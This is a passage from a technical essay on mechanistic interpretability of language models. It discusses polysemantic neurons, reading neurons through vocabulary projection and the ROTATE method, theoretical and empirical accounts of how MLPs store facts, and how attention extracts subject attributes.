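The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it can hold only that many perpendicular directions. A model may need to represent far more concepts, and it can do so by letting their directions overlap slightly. Each neuron's vectors then have components along many concept directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes.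 For example, concept directions could be perpendicular but not line up with individual neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Some measurements probably also overstate how polysemantic neurons are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons shared by two senses of a word encode the word's form, so a neuron that is active for both river banks and financial banks may only be encoding the word "bank".

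### Two concepts in one vector

A list ranks tokens by their total score, which can hide the parts of a mixed vector. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and two perpendicular directions of length 1, *a* for drinks and *b* for courts of law. Projecting *a* gives each of 30 drink words a score of 10, and projecting *b* does the same for 30 court words. All other scores are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

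If a value vector is 0.71a + 0.71b, all 60 words score about 7.1, far above everything else. The top 50 tokens include both drinks and court words, and a person would probably recognise both themes.

If the value vector is 0.98a + 0.2b, the drink words score about 9.8 and the court words about 2. More than 1,100 unrelated tokens also score above 2 by chance, so a typical court word ranks about 1,200th, while the top 30 tokens are all drinks.

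The court component can still change the prediction more, because the list ranks tokens by how much the vector raises their logits, and the effect on the prediction also depends on how likely each token already was. With a coefficient of 1, this vector multiplies the unnormalised probability of "coffee" by about 18,000 and that of "judge" by only 7.4. But in a sentence about a trial, "judge" might start at 10% and "coffee" at one in ten million, in which case their unnormalised probabilities become 0.74 and 0.0018.

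The list becomes harder to interpret as the number of concepts grows. If a value vector is the sum of 25 such directions, each with a weight of 0.2, about 40 of its top 50 tokens belong to one or another of the 25 concepts, an average of fewer than two per concept. An annotator who needs four related words would probably find no pattern, even though the vector consists entirely of clean concepts.

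### How ROTATE searches for concepts

Avrahamy and colleagues try to recover such concepts from the weights alone. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one weight vector w and looks for a similar vector v with a high vocabulary kurtosis, meaning that its projection singles out a few tokens. They call each v a vocabulary channel. The search minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's projection) + 1 − cos(v, w)

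The first term rewards a sharply peaked projection, the second penalises turning away from the neuron, and λ sets the balance between them.

To produce v, ROTATE multiplies w by a reflection matrix, I − 2hhᵀ/|h|², where h is a vector that the search adjusts in up to 3,000 small steps from a random start. A reflection preserves length, and setting h = w − v turns w into any chosen v of the same length. The matrix therefore doesn't restrict which directions the search can reach, and only the cosine term ties the result to the neuron. This also explains why using two reflections instead of one made almost no difference in the researchers' tests.

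Repeating the search tends to find the same channel again, so after each round ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, which removes them from the kurtosis calculation. It runs 50 rounds, each starting from the original w, and masks known glitch tokens from the beginning. An ordinary top-token list doesn't mask glitch tokens, so they can appear at either end of it.

After 50 rounds, the channels together reproduce the original vector, w, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. This is weak evidence that they are its real components, because the loss keeps every channel fairly close to w. Fifty otherwise random vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with w would also sum to a vector with a similarity of about 0.95. The channels' stability across runs is better evidence. When the researchers ran ROTATE from four random starts on 50 neurons, matched channels had an average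 cosine similarity of 0.9.

The decomposition also depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the channels covered more of the original vector but overlapped heavily, and at 0.5 they were more distinct but covered less. A neuron therefore doesn't have one definite set of concepts for the method to uncover.

### Tests on input weights

ROTATE's main scores are for w_gate, one of a gated neuron's two input vectors, so they measure how well the channels explain when a neuron fires, not what it writes.

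Avrahamy and colleagues took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and a few texts that matched it strongly. To test faithfulness, they had a language model write 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the first set. To test completeness, they gave a judge model a text that strongly activated the neuron and had it pick the matching channel's description from five options. The other four options described channels of other neurons, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

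For comparison, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They described the 15 dictionary directions most aligned with each neuron in two ways, and the table shows the better result.

| Measure and method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
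|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness: sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness: chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness: ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Completeness: sparse autoencoder | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Completeness: chance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

ROTATE did best in every layer, though more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. Because the descriptions also used texts, the scores don't measure how well descriptions based on the tokens alone would do.

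The researchers also tried reading further down the raw list. They treated the top 50 tokens of the neuron's own projection as one concept, masked them, treated the next 50 as another, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, this scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 4% for completeness, both below chance. A judge choosing among five descriptions should pick even a useless one about 20% of the time, so the judge must have actively avoided these, perhaps because they read as vague or incoherent next to the others. The result still suggests that reading a longer list can't replace separating the concepts.

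In another sample of 20 gate neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top 50 tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's raw projection. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that direct projection never reaches. But the tokens' median rank in the raw projection was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the median of about 128,000 expected for random tokens. In the example with 25 concepts, by contrast, a typical concept word ranks about 1,500th out of 50,000, because each component raises the scores of its own words.

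Such a high median has at least two possible explanations. Many channels could consist of tokens near the bottom of the raw ranking, which would balance those near the top. Or the search could have moved far enough from w to add concepts that the neuron doesn't contain. The full distribution of ranks would help decide between them, since only the first would produce clusters at both ends.

### A test on value vectors

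For value vectors, the researchers used Patchscopes, which inserts an internal vector into a model as it processes a prompt and lets the model generate words from that vector. Their prompt repeats a few words, as in "cat → cat", and ends with a placeholder that they replaced with the value vector. They counted how many of the generated tokens were among a channel's top 50, then removed the channel from the vector and counted again.

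Removing a channel reduced the share of its tokens by 87% to 90% on average. Removing a different channel from the same neuron increased that share by 14% to 24% on average, but individual cases varied widely, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points.

The test is evidence that the value vectors contain the concepts, since the model generated the concepts' tokens before the researchers removed anything. But the test inserts the vector before the first layer, in place of a word's embedding, at up to 400 times its normal length. In ordinary use, the neuron adds the vector to a residual stream that already contains a lot of other information. The test doesn't show which tokens the neuron promotes in that setting, or how strongly.

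### When the bottom of the list matters

When a gated neuron's coefficient is negative, the tokens at the bottom of its list gain the most. For strong activations, the coefficient's sign usually depends on x·w_in, because the Swish factor is never far below zero.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* points out that negating both w_in and the value vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. Doing so reverses the order of the neuron's token list, so the choice of which end is the top is arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each gated neuron as two units with opposite output vectors, one for each sign.

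The sign of a neuron's activation also matters in factual recall. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They singled out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions for this question, and 13 of them had negative activations. One of these 13, in layer 23, was the most influential of the neurons that push the model to name a capital. Across 50 such questions, changing this neuron's activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The top of this neuron's list shows tokens that it suppresses on these questions.

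Avrahamy and colleagues describe in detail a neuron with two functions, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. To tell which end of a channel's ranking has the extreme scores, they use skewness, the average of ((z_w − μ)/σ)³ over the vocabulary. It is positive if the extreme tokens are at the top and negative if they are at the bottom.

| | Positive coefficient | Negative coefficient |
|---|---|---|
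| Active on | Comparisons in code, text about plus and minus signs | "it wasn't until 1817", "for many years" |
| Strongest example | +2.76 | −4.53 |
| Tokens promoted | "negative", "positive", closing brackets, dashes | "wasn't", "didn't", "until", "hasta", "wait", "waiting" |

The two functions are quite different, and in these examples the neuron is more active in the negative direction. The tokens in the table come from six channels, so even someone who checked both ends of the raw list might miss some of them. As with the examples in the previous section, one neuron doesn't show how common this is.

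### Functions without words

ROTATE can only find concepts that correspond to groups of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that it misses neurons that regulate the model's confidence or track a token's position in the text. Such neurons can have a clear function but a meaningless top-token list.

For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose activation depends on the number of characters since the last line break. The count helps the model predict where the line will end, but there may be no group of words that expresses "about 40 characters into the line".

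*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a concept can match no tokens in the middle layers and become readable as tokens only in the final ones. If a neuron writes such a concept before the final layers, its top-token list may not show it.

### Combining lists with activating texts

Most automatic descriptions of neurons are based on texts rather than token lists. A language model is given the texts that activate a neuron most and describes what they have in common. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared these descriptions with ones based on the top and bottom 50 tokens of the output projection.

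Researchers tested how well descriptions based on activating texts and descriptions based on token lists predicted what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects generated text. For 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions from activating texts passed the first test 85.6% of the time and those from token lists 71.2%, where a useless description would pass about half the time. In the second test, a judge saw a description and three texts, and had to pick the text generated while the neuron was amplified. Token lists did better than activating texts here, but the best methods scored only 45% to 50% on MLP features, compared with 33% for guessing. So token lists contain information about a neuron's effect that activating texts lack, although neither predicts the effect well.

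The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 sparse-autoencoder features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and complemented each other for 23%. For another 23%, the token list gave a broader concept than the texts, and the remaining 13% had no clear relation. One complementary feature is active on texts about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who saw only the list would take this for a feature about military conflict.

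### Are neurons the wrong unit?

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* found that the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder were only slightly easier to interpret than raw neurons. The difference should be much larger if the main problem with neurons is that they mix concepts. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an automatic score for how well a short description predicts activations was 0.78 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.71 for raw neurons. Keeping only the ten largest neuron activations at each position raised the neurons' score to 0.77. However, a model with random weights scored 0.68, so the score leaves little room for differences between methods.

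One of the researchers also judged 50 neurons and 50 sparse-autoencoder features from their activating texts, without knowing which were which, and could not interpret 36 of the neurons or 35 of the features. The two methods therefore did about equally well partly because the researcher could not interpret most of the units from either one.

The same paper includes a benchmark closer to factual recall, which tests attributes of entities, such as the capital of Japan. Interventions changed the intended attribute only about 1% of the time for neurons and 0.2% for sparse autoencoder features.

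Shabalin and Piotrowski's results help explain why neurons do so well in some comparisons. At their highest activations, neurons were about as coherent as the features of a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate an MLP layer with units that are rarely active. Over the full range of activations, the neurons were clearly less coherent. Researchers who look only at the texts that activate a neuron most will therefore underestimate how many concepts it responds to.

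A neuron's value vector is fixed, so a neuron that is active for two reasons promotes the tokens for both each time it fires with a given sign. Other neurons then have to cancel or outweigh the tokens that don't fit the context.

### Is the information just further down the list?

Projection turns a vector of 2,304 numbers in Gemma into 256,000 scores, and one can recover the vector from the scores as long as the unembedding matrix has full rank. This is true of any vector, even a random one. A defender of vocabulary projection could therefore say that all these concepts are in vocabulary space and that the first 50 tokens are just a poor summary of it, but would still need to show that the scores contain concepts the neuron actually uses.

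ROTATE provides some evidence of this for input weights and less for value vectors. The coherence of its channels is not enough evidence on its own, because a search for directions that single out related tokens might succeed from almost any starting point. Running ROTATE on random vectors of the same length would show how much of the coherence comes from the search.

Even if the reply is right, token lists lose much of their appeal. Projecting a value vector takes one matrix multiplication and gives one list. With ROTATE, the 9,216 value vectors in one layer of Gemma 2 2B would give 460,800 lists, and someone would still have to work out which of them matter for a given prompt.

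A test on facts would be more informative. One could run the model on "Beats Music is owned by" and look for neurons at the final position that raise the score of "Apple" even though "Apple" is far down their token lists. If one of these neurons has a channel with "Apple" near the top, removing that channel from the neuron's value vector should lower the probability of "Apple" much more than removing an equally large part of the vector in another direction.

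## Facts spread over many neurons

ROTATE can recover a concept that a neuron's top-token list misses if the concept makes up a noticeable part of that neuron's value vector. It can't recover "Apple" if the concept is spread over thousands of value vectors and is too small a part of each to notice. Researchers have studied this possibility by designing MLPs that store a given set of facts and by trying to decompose trained ones.

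### A table with one row per fact

The easiest memory to read is a table in which every fact has its own neuron. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) construct an MLP of roughly this kind in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. They use it as a simple fixed memory in a proof about fine-tuning and don't present it as a model of how real MLPs work.

In this set-up, every subject, relation and answer has an embedding of length 1, all the embeddings are perpendicular to each other, and the same vectors serve as the unembedding matrix. The MLP has three neurons for each pair of a subject and an answer. The neuron used to recall the answer has an input vector equal to the subject's embedding plus the embeddings of all relations that connect the pair. Its value vector is exactly the answer's embedding. The other two neurons supply the relation from the subject and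 answer, and the subject from the relation and answer.

The activation function squares each neuron's dot product with the input. For "Beats Music is owned by", the input is the sum of the embeddings of "Beats Music" and "is owned by". The neuron for Beats Music and Apple matches both embeddings, so its dot product is 2 and its coefficient is 4. A neuron that matches only one has a coefficient of 1. Adding up all the neurons' outputs gives "Apple" a score of 4, every other answer 2, and each subject and relation 1.

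Projecting the value vector of the Beats Music neuron onto the vocabulary gives "Apple" a score of 1 and every other token 0. The subject, Beats Music, is just as easy to read from the neuron's input vector.

The drawback is the MLP's size. With 1,000 subjects and ten relations, there are 10,000 facts, each with one of 1,000 possible answers. The MLP needs 3 million neurons to store them, and perpendicular embeddings need at least 2,011 dimensions, so it has about 12 billion parameters, or 1.2 million per fact. Dropping the neurons for subject-answer pairs that no relation connects would still leave about 12,000 parameters per fact, although picking one answer out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information.

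### An answer that no neuron ranks first

A memory can be much smaller if each neuron helps store several facts. Suppose three neurons together store who owns Beats Music, who owns YouTube and who makes PlayStation. Neurons 1 and 2 are active for Beats Music, 2 and 3 for YouTube, and 1 and 3 for PlayStation. Each active neuron has a coefficient of 2. The table shows the projections of the three value vectors and of the MLP output for Beats Music.

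| Token | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | Output for Beats Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sony | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| headphones | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| music | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| video | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

No value vector ranks a company first, but their sum ranks "Apple" first. The same is true of "Google" for YouTube and "Sony" for PlayStation. If all six tokens start out equally likely, at 17%, neuron 1 alone would lower the probability of "Apple" to 11%, because "headphones" gains more. Neuron 2 alone would also lower it to 11%, but the two neurons together would raise it to 76%.

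At one fact per pair, three neurons can store only three facts, but a hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs and could store 4,950 facts. Each value vector would then give the same score to 99 answers, of which a top-ten list could show at most ten. Removing one neuron would damage all 99 facts that depend on it.

In a compressed memory, the MLP output is easier to read than the value vectors. The 2022 annotation study of GPT-2 and WikiLM found the opposite. The two results are compatible because the annotators looked for a theme among 30 tokens, whereas a compressed memory only has to rank one token first.

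### What theory puts in one value vector

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved how much of this sharing is possible. They give inputs and answers random embeddings instead of perpendicular ones, so the embeddings overlap slightly, typically by about 0.05 in 400 dimensions.

In a simplified form of their MLP, the input vectors are random too. Neuron i's value vector is a weighted sum of the unembedding vectors of all the stored answers, and the weight of each answer depends on how well its fact's input happens to match neuron i's input vector. If u_f(x) is the unembedding vector of the answer to input x, and e_x is the embedding of x, the output of the whole layer is approximately

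MLP(e_x) ≈ Σ u_f(x′) (e_x·e_x′)ᵏ

with the sum running over all stored inputs x′. The right answer has a weight of 1, because e_x·e_x = 1. With k = 3, a typical wrong answer has a weight of 0.05³, or 0.000125. The number of facts that fit grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. When the researchers trained small MLPs to store associations with at least 99% accuracy, capacity grew at the predicted rate.

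A rough calculation shows how little one of these value vectors would reveal. Suppose the memory holds 40,000 facts with different answers in 400 dimensions. In suitable units, the Beats Music fact's contribution to a neuron's score for "Apple" has a typical size of 1, while overlaps with all the other answers add noise with a typical size of √(40,000/400), or 10. The tokens at the top of the neuron's list are therefore mostly there by chance. On the right prompt, the fact's contributions add up across neurons while the noise partly cancels, but it takes roughly 2,000 neurons for "Apple" to reliably score higher than all the other answers.

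In another design, the value vectors contain no facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) splits the MLP into an encoder, which turns each input into a short numerical code for its answer, and a decoder, which expands the code into a full output vector. The decoder can be a random matrix because random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so the expanded code still matches the right answer best.

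Each number in the code comes from its own group of neurons, which all have the same value vector, one column of the random matrix. The facts determine only the input weights, so the MLP could store a completely different set of facts with the same value vectors. Every top-token list in this MLP is therefore a list for a random vector, although the MLP answers every question correctly.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, return to value vectors that mix all the stored answers, with a more efficient construction. They split the right answer's lead over a rival into a signal from the fact itself and cross-talk from all the others. With evenly spread embeddings, F facts, m neurons and d dimensions, the smallest lead is at least

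1 − C √(F log F / (m·d))

where C is a constant. As long as m·d grows in step with F log F, the lead stays positive. A small lead isn't enough inside a transformer, because attention passes the MLP an imperfect copy of the stored input. In their experiments, recall lagged until the lead was well above zero.

They also prove that any MLP can be rewritten as a memory that mixes its stored outputs, provided a certain matrix is invertible. We can't learn from this result how a trained MLP stores facts, because it also applies to a table with one row per fact.

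Facts can also be stored outside the MLP. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store facts in which each subject's embedding is a sum of vectors for its attributes, one per relation, and the MLP only selects the one for the relation in the prompt. A one-layer transformer trained on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 random relations learned a solution of this kind. The researchers then froze it, replaced all the facts with new ones, and computed new subject embeddings to match. The MLP retrieved many of the new facts without retraining, so it could not have been a lookup table of the old ones.

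This account is harder to apply to Beats Music, which is two words and has no embedding of its own. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models the sum may form in intermediate layers, in which case the weights that build it still have to contain the facts.

| Memory | Size needed for F facts | What one value vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Three neurons per subject-answer pair, and at least one dimension per token | Exactly one answer, one subject, or the relations of one pair |
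| Nichani and colleagues | Parameters grow as F, times logarithmic factors | A weighted sum of all answers |
| Dugan and colleagues | Parameters grow as F × log(number of answers), if the answer embeddings are well spread | A random direction |
| Garcia and colleagues | Parameters grow as F log F, with evenly spread embeddings | A weighted sum of all answers |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | MLP width and embedding dimension grow as relations × log(subjects), with one embedding per subject | Part of a general selector |

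### Why trained models probably compress

These constructions show what is possible, but not what training produces. The main reason to expect compression in real models is how efficiently they store facts. Dugan and colleagues cite several studies in which trained language models stored facts within a constant factor of the best possible rate. In their own tests, MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about one-twentieth as many parameters as the encoder-decoder design, which is itself far smaller than a table. Garcia and colleagues argue that one neuron per fact can't explain such rates.

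*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) notes that language models often store more facts than they have neurons, so some neurons must help store more than one fact.

But neither argument rules out readable value vectors, because many facts can share an attribute, as they do in CounterFact. A single neuron with "baseball" at the top of its list could help a model recall the sport of thousands of players. A model could also use readable neurons for common attributes and compressed storage for the rest.

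### Fact Finding

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used 1,500 athletes and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

Names were chosen because the parts of a name reveal little on their own. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that doesn't mean someone called Michael Duncan does. The model has to combine the two words in a non-linear way, which MLPs can do.

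The team first removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need. In the full model, the first two attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the name into a vector from which one can read the sport with a linear function, and later attention heads carry the sport to the final position. The team kept only the combined name and the five MLP layers. They read the sport using the directions that one attention head in layer 16 turns into the three sports' logits. This gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set of two-token names.

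A few layers do most of the lookup, and their combined output can be read through the right attention head. The Google DeepMind team then tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron, as it describes in the third post of the series.

The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a person's full name and directly output all the facts the model has stored about that person. The researchers tested three predictions of this hypothesis.

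Cutting the connections between the five MLPs reduced performance considerably, especially when the connections came from layer 2. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence that neurons in different layers work together, because later layers might need only a fixed contribution from earlier ones.

The team tested whether the same neurons write all the facts about a person, in which case each neuron should matter equally for every fact. They found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on every fact. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

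For the median neuron, only about 23% of the extra response to the full name "Michael Jordan" arose in the neuron's own activation function. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers had done much of the combining. If the neuron itself detected the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", most of the extra response should have arisen in its activation function.

The researchers also considered the hypothesis that early layers scramble names, so that similar names no longer have similar vectors, and later layers look up the result. The MLPs broke up much of the similarity between names. However, a linear classifier could already recover some information about the sport in the early layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis was false in its strict form but might be partly true.

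### The baseball neuron

One neuron did have a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time. Setting its activation to the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which corresponds to a fall in the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. Setting it to zero lowered the probability to about 57%.

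This neuron is important, but the model mostly works without it. It partly amplifies information already present, since its input vector overlaps with its own value vector and with the directions that the later attention head reads as baseball. It also responds to text unrelated to baseball, such as "External" in "External Links" and "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

The baseball neuron is roughly what we would expect if value vectors encode shared attributes. The results for Michael Jordan's nine facts also fit this, because a basketball neuron and a Chicago neuron would matter for different facts about him. But the team couldn't find a readable account of how the model gets from a particular name to the right attribute.

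### Can a lookup have readable steps?

Nanda and colleagues stopped after six or seven months of full-time work. They suspected the mechanism might be impossible to interpret, but said they were nowhere near ruling out an interpretation. Their data, 1,500 facts for about 50,000 neurons, could also fit many different explanations.

They offer a general argument for why they got stuck. When a network solves a problem by following a rule, the rule has intermediate results that one can hope to find inside the network. Memorised facts follow no such rule, so knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help work out that George Brett plays baseball. The only meaningful things to find during a pure lookup are therefore the input, such as "the first name is George", and rough early versions of the answer. The rest could be any arrangement of weights that gives the right results, and most such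 arrangements are messy.

As a check, the team trained small MLPs to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked.

The argument is plausible, but it only shows that we have no reason to expect readable steps, not that there are none. A table with one row per fact is also a pure lookup, and it is easy to read. A model is unlikely to learn such a table because it would be so large, so the argument depends on how strongly training favours compression. Real facts also aren't completely random, since names contain some clues to nationality and therefore to sport.

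The argument mainly gives reason to doubt that the individual terms in the sum will make sense. It still allows for rough versions of the answer in the partial sums, which a projection of the MLP output or the residual stream could pick up. Nanda later called the results fairly negative and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders.

### The knowledge neuron thesis

The knowledge neuron thesis is the view that a few neurons store each fact. Dai and colleagues proposed it in 2022 after finding that suppressing small sets of neurons made a model less likely to give the right answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that the thesis is at best an oversimplification.

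The method scores each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the resulting changes in the answer's probability. Apart from numerical error, this score equals the drop in probability from setting that neuron alone to zero. The method then keeps neurons that score highly on many prompts for the same fact, and adjusts the threshold until two to five are left. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly a product of the method, which would also return two to five neurons for a fact spread over 2,000.

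A high score doesn't show that a neuron stores the fact, because a neuron that affects how the model uses the fact could score just as high. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons in GPT-2's last MLP raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average.

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, looking in BERT for neurons that make "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, and it found the plural one for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, as well as "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before plural nouns.

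The suppression rarely changed BERT's choice of word. BERT initially preferred the grammatical word in 97% to 100% of cases across four sets of sentences, and the suppression lowered that rate by at most 5.2 percentage points. Niu and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation of factual edits, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

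Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues developed to edit a fact by changing MLP weights. The edited models gave the new answer in at least 96% of cases, but the edits didn't carry over to related prompts. After an edit changed its answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

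The capital test is weaker evidence than it appears. In Huang and colleagues' table, different neurons supply the answer from the subject and the subject from the answer, so changing the neurons for one direction would not affect the other, yet the table clearly stores the fact. The toothache example is stronger evidence because its two prompts ask the same question in the same direction. But whether a pattern that works for "toothache" and not for "tooth pain" counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. An explanation of why a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" has to account for the pattern whether or not it counts as knowledge.

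### Stored in the MLP, or in one neuron

The best defense of the thesis is to drop the claim that a fact is stored in a small number of neurons. If a fact is spread over many neurons, suppressing two of them should change the probabilities a little and rarely change the answer, as Niu and colleagues found. *The Knowledge Microscope*, a paper in the same tradition, accepts that facts can be spread out this way and that the neurons found by the search have a limited effect. It proposes studying features, directions that combine many neurons, and finds that they have more influence on the model's answers.

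This reply supports the claim that MLPs store facts, but not the claim that one can find a fact in a particular neuron. Experiments on whole layers support the first claim. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around a fixed MLP that stored who wrote which books, then replaced the MLP with one in which 10% of the facts were different. The edited model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines learning the new facts, keeping the old ones and handling paraphrases, compared with 0.550 for the best conventional editing method.

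The model in this experiment had learned to rely on that MLP from the start, so the result doesn't show where an ordinary language model stores its facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer could store all its facts in its attention weights instead. The *Fact Finding* results are more relevant because they come from an ordinary pretrained model, although they cover only one kind of fact.

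Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders. This is evidence that the number of neurons behind a given answer is manageable, which makes listing them more practical. But the neurons on a short list can still have output vectors like those in the three-neuron example, where "Apple" comes first only in the sum.

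## Attributes stored at the subject and extracted by attention

Much of the MLP activity behind a recalled fact happens at the subject's words, several tokens before the answer. In "Beats Music is owned by", what the MLPs add at "Music" can influence the answer only after attention carries it to the final position, "by".

In their 2023 study of GPT-2 and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues describe how the models recall a fact in three steps. In the early layers, MLPs at the last-subject position add information about many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", these MLPs can't select the owner because the last-subject position, "Music", receives no information from the later words "is owned by". Meanwhile, the final position collects information about the relation. In later layers, attention heads at the final position read the subject's vector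 and write the requested attribute.

### Blocking attention to the subject

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when information moves. Setting a position's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax makes its weight exactly zero, so the head gets no information from that position, and the other weights increase so that they still sum to one. Geva and colleagues did this for every head in a window of consecutive layers (nine of GPT-2's 48, or five of GPT-J's 28). They moved the window through the model and recorded how the answer's probability changed.

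When the final position couldn't attend to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%, which would take it from 50% to 20%. The largest drops came from blocking attention in windows of middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and these drops came from earlier layers.

These numbers are inflated because GPT models' predictions get worse whenever the final position can't attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, and the subject often comes first. With the first token left visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. The effect of blocking the relation shrank more. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, it had reduced the probability by about 20%, but with the first token visible the reduction was less than 5%.

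The researchers also blocked all of the subject's tokens except one. The model usually still made the same prediction when the visible token was the last one, but the prediction's probability fell by 50% to 100% when it was an earlier one. This is good evidence that the model gathers the information it uses for the prediction at the last-subject position.

Knockout can also underestimate the subject's role, because it cuts only the direct connection. Information that has already moved from "Music" to "owned" can still reach "by" from there.

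### Measuring what the subject's vector contains

These experiments show that important information moves from the subject to the final position, but not what that information is. To find out, Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream at the last-subject position onto the vocabulary and looked at the top 50 tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the list from layer 22 of GPT-J includes "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

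They quantified this observation with the attributes rate, the share of the top 50 tokens that belong to a set of tokens collected from Wikipedia for each subject. To build each set, they retrieved 100 paragraphs with a standard search algorithm and kept those that contained the subject's exact name, in the text or in a title. They then split the paragraphs into tokens and dropped duplicates, stopwords and anything shorter than three characters. This left an average of 1,154 tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J.

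Fifty tokens drawn evenly from GPT-2's vocabulary would score about 2%. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the other positions tested.

The measure's name overstates what it measures, since a word can appear in a paragraph about a subject without being one of its attributes. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If a paragraph that names Sukarno also mentions Thailand, "Thailand" counts as a success. The rate therefore measures topic more than stored facts, and a vector could score 50% without containing the answer to any question in the dataset.

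### Which layers supply the attributes

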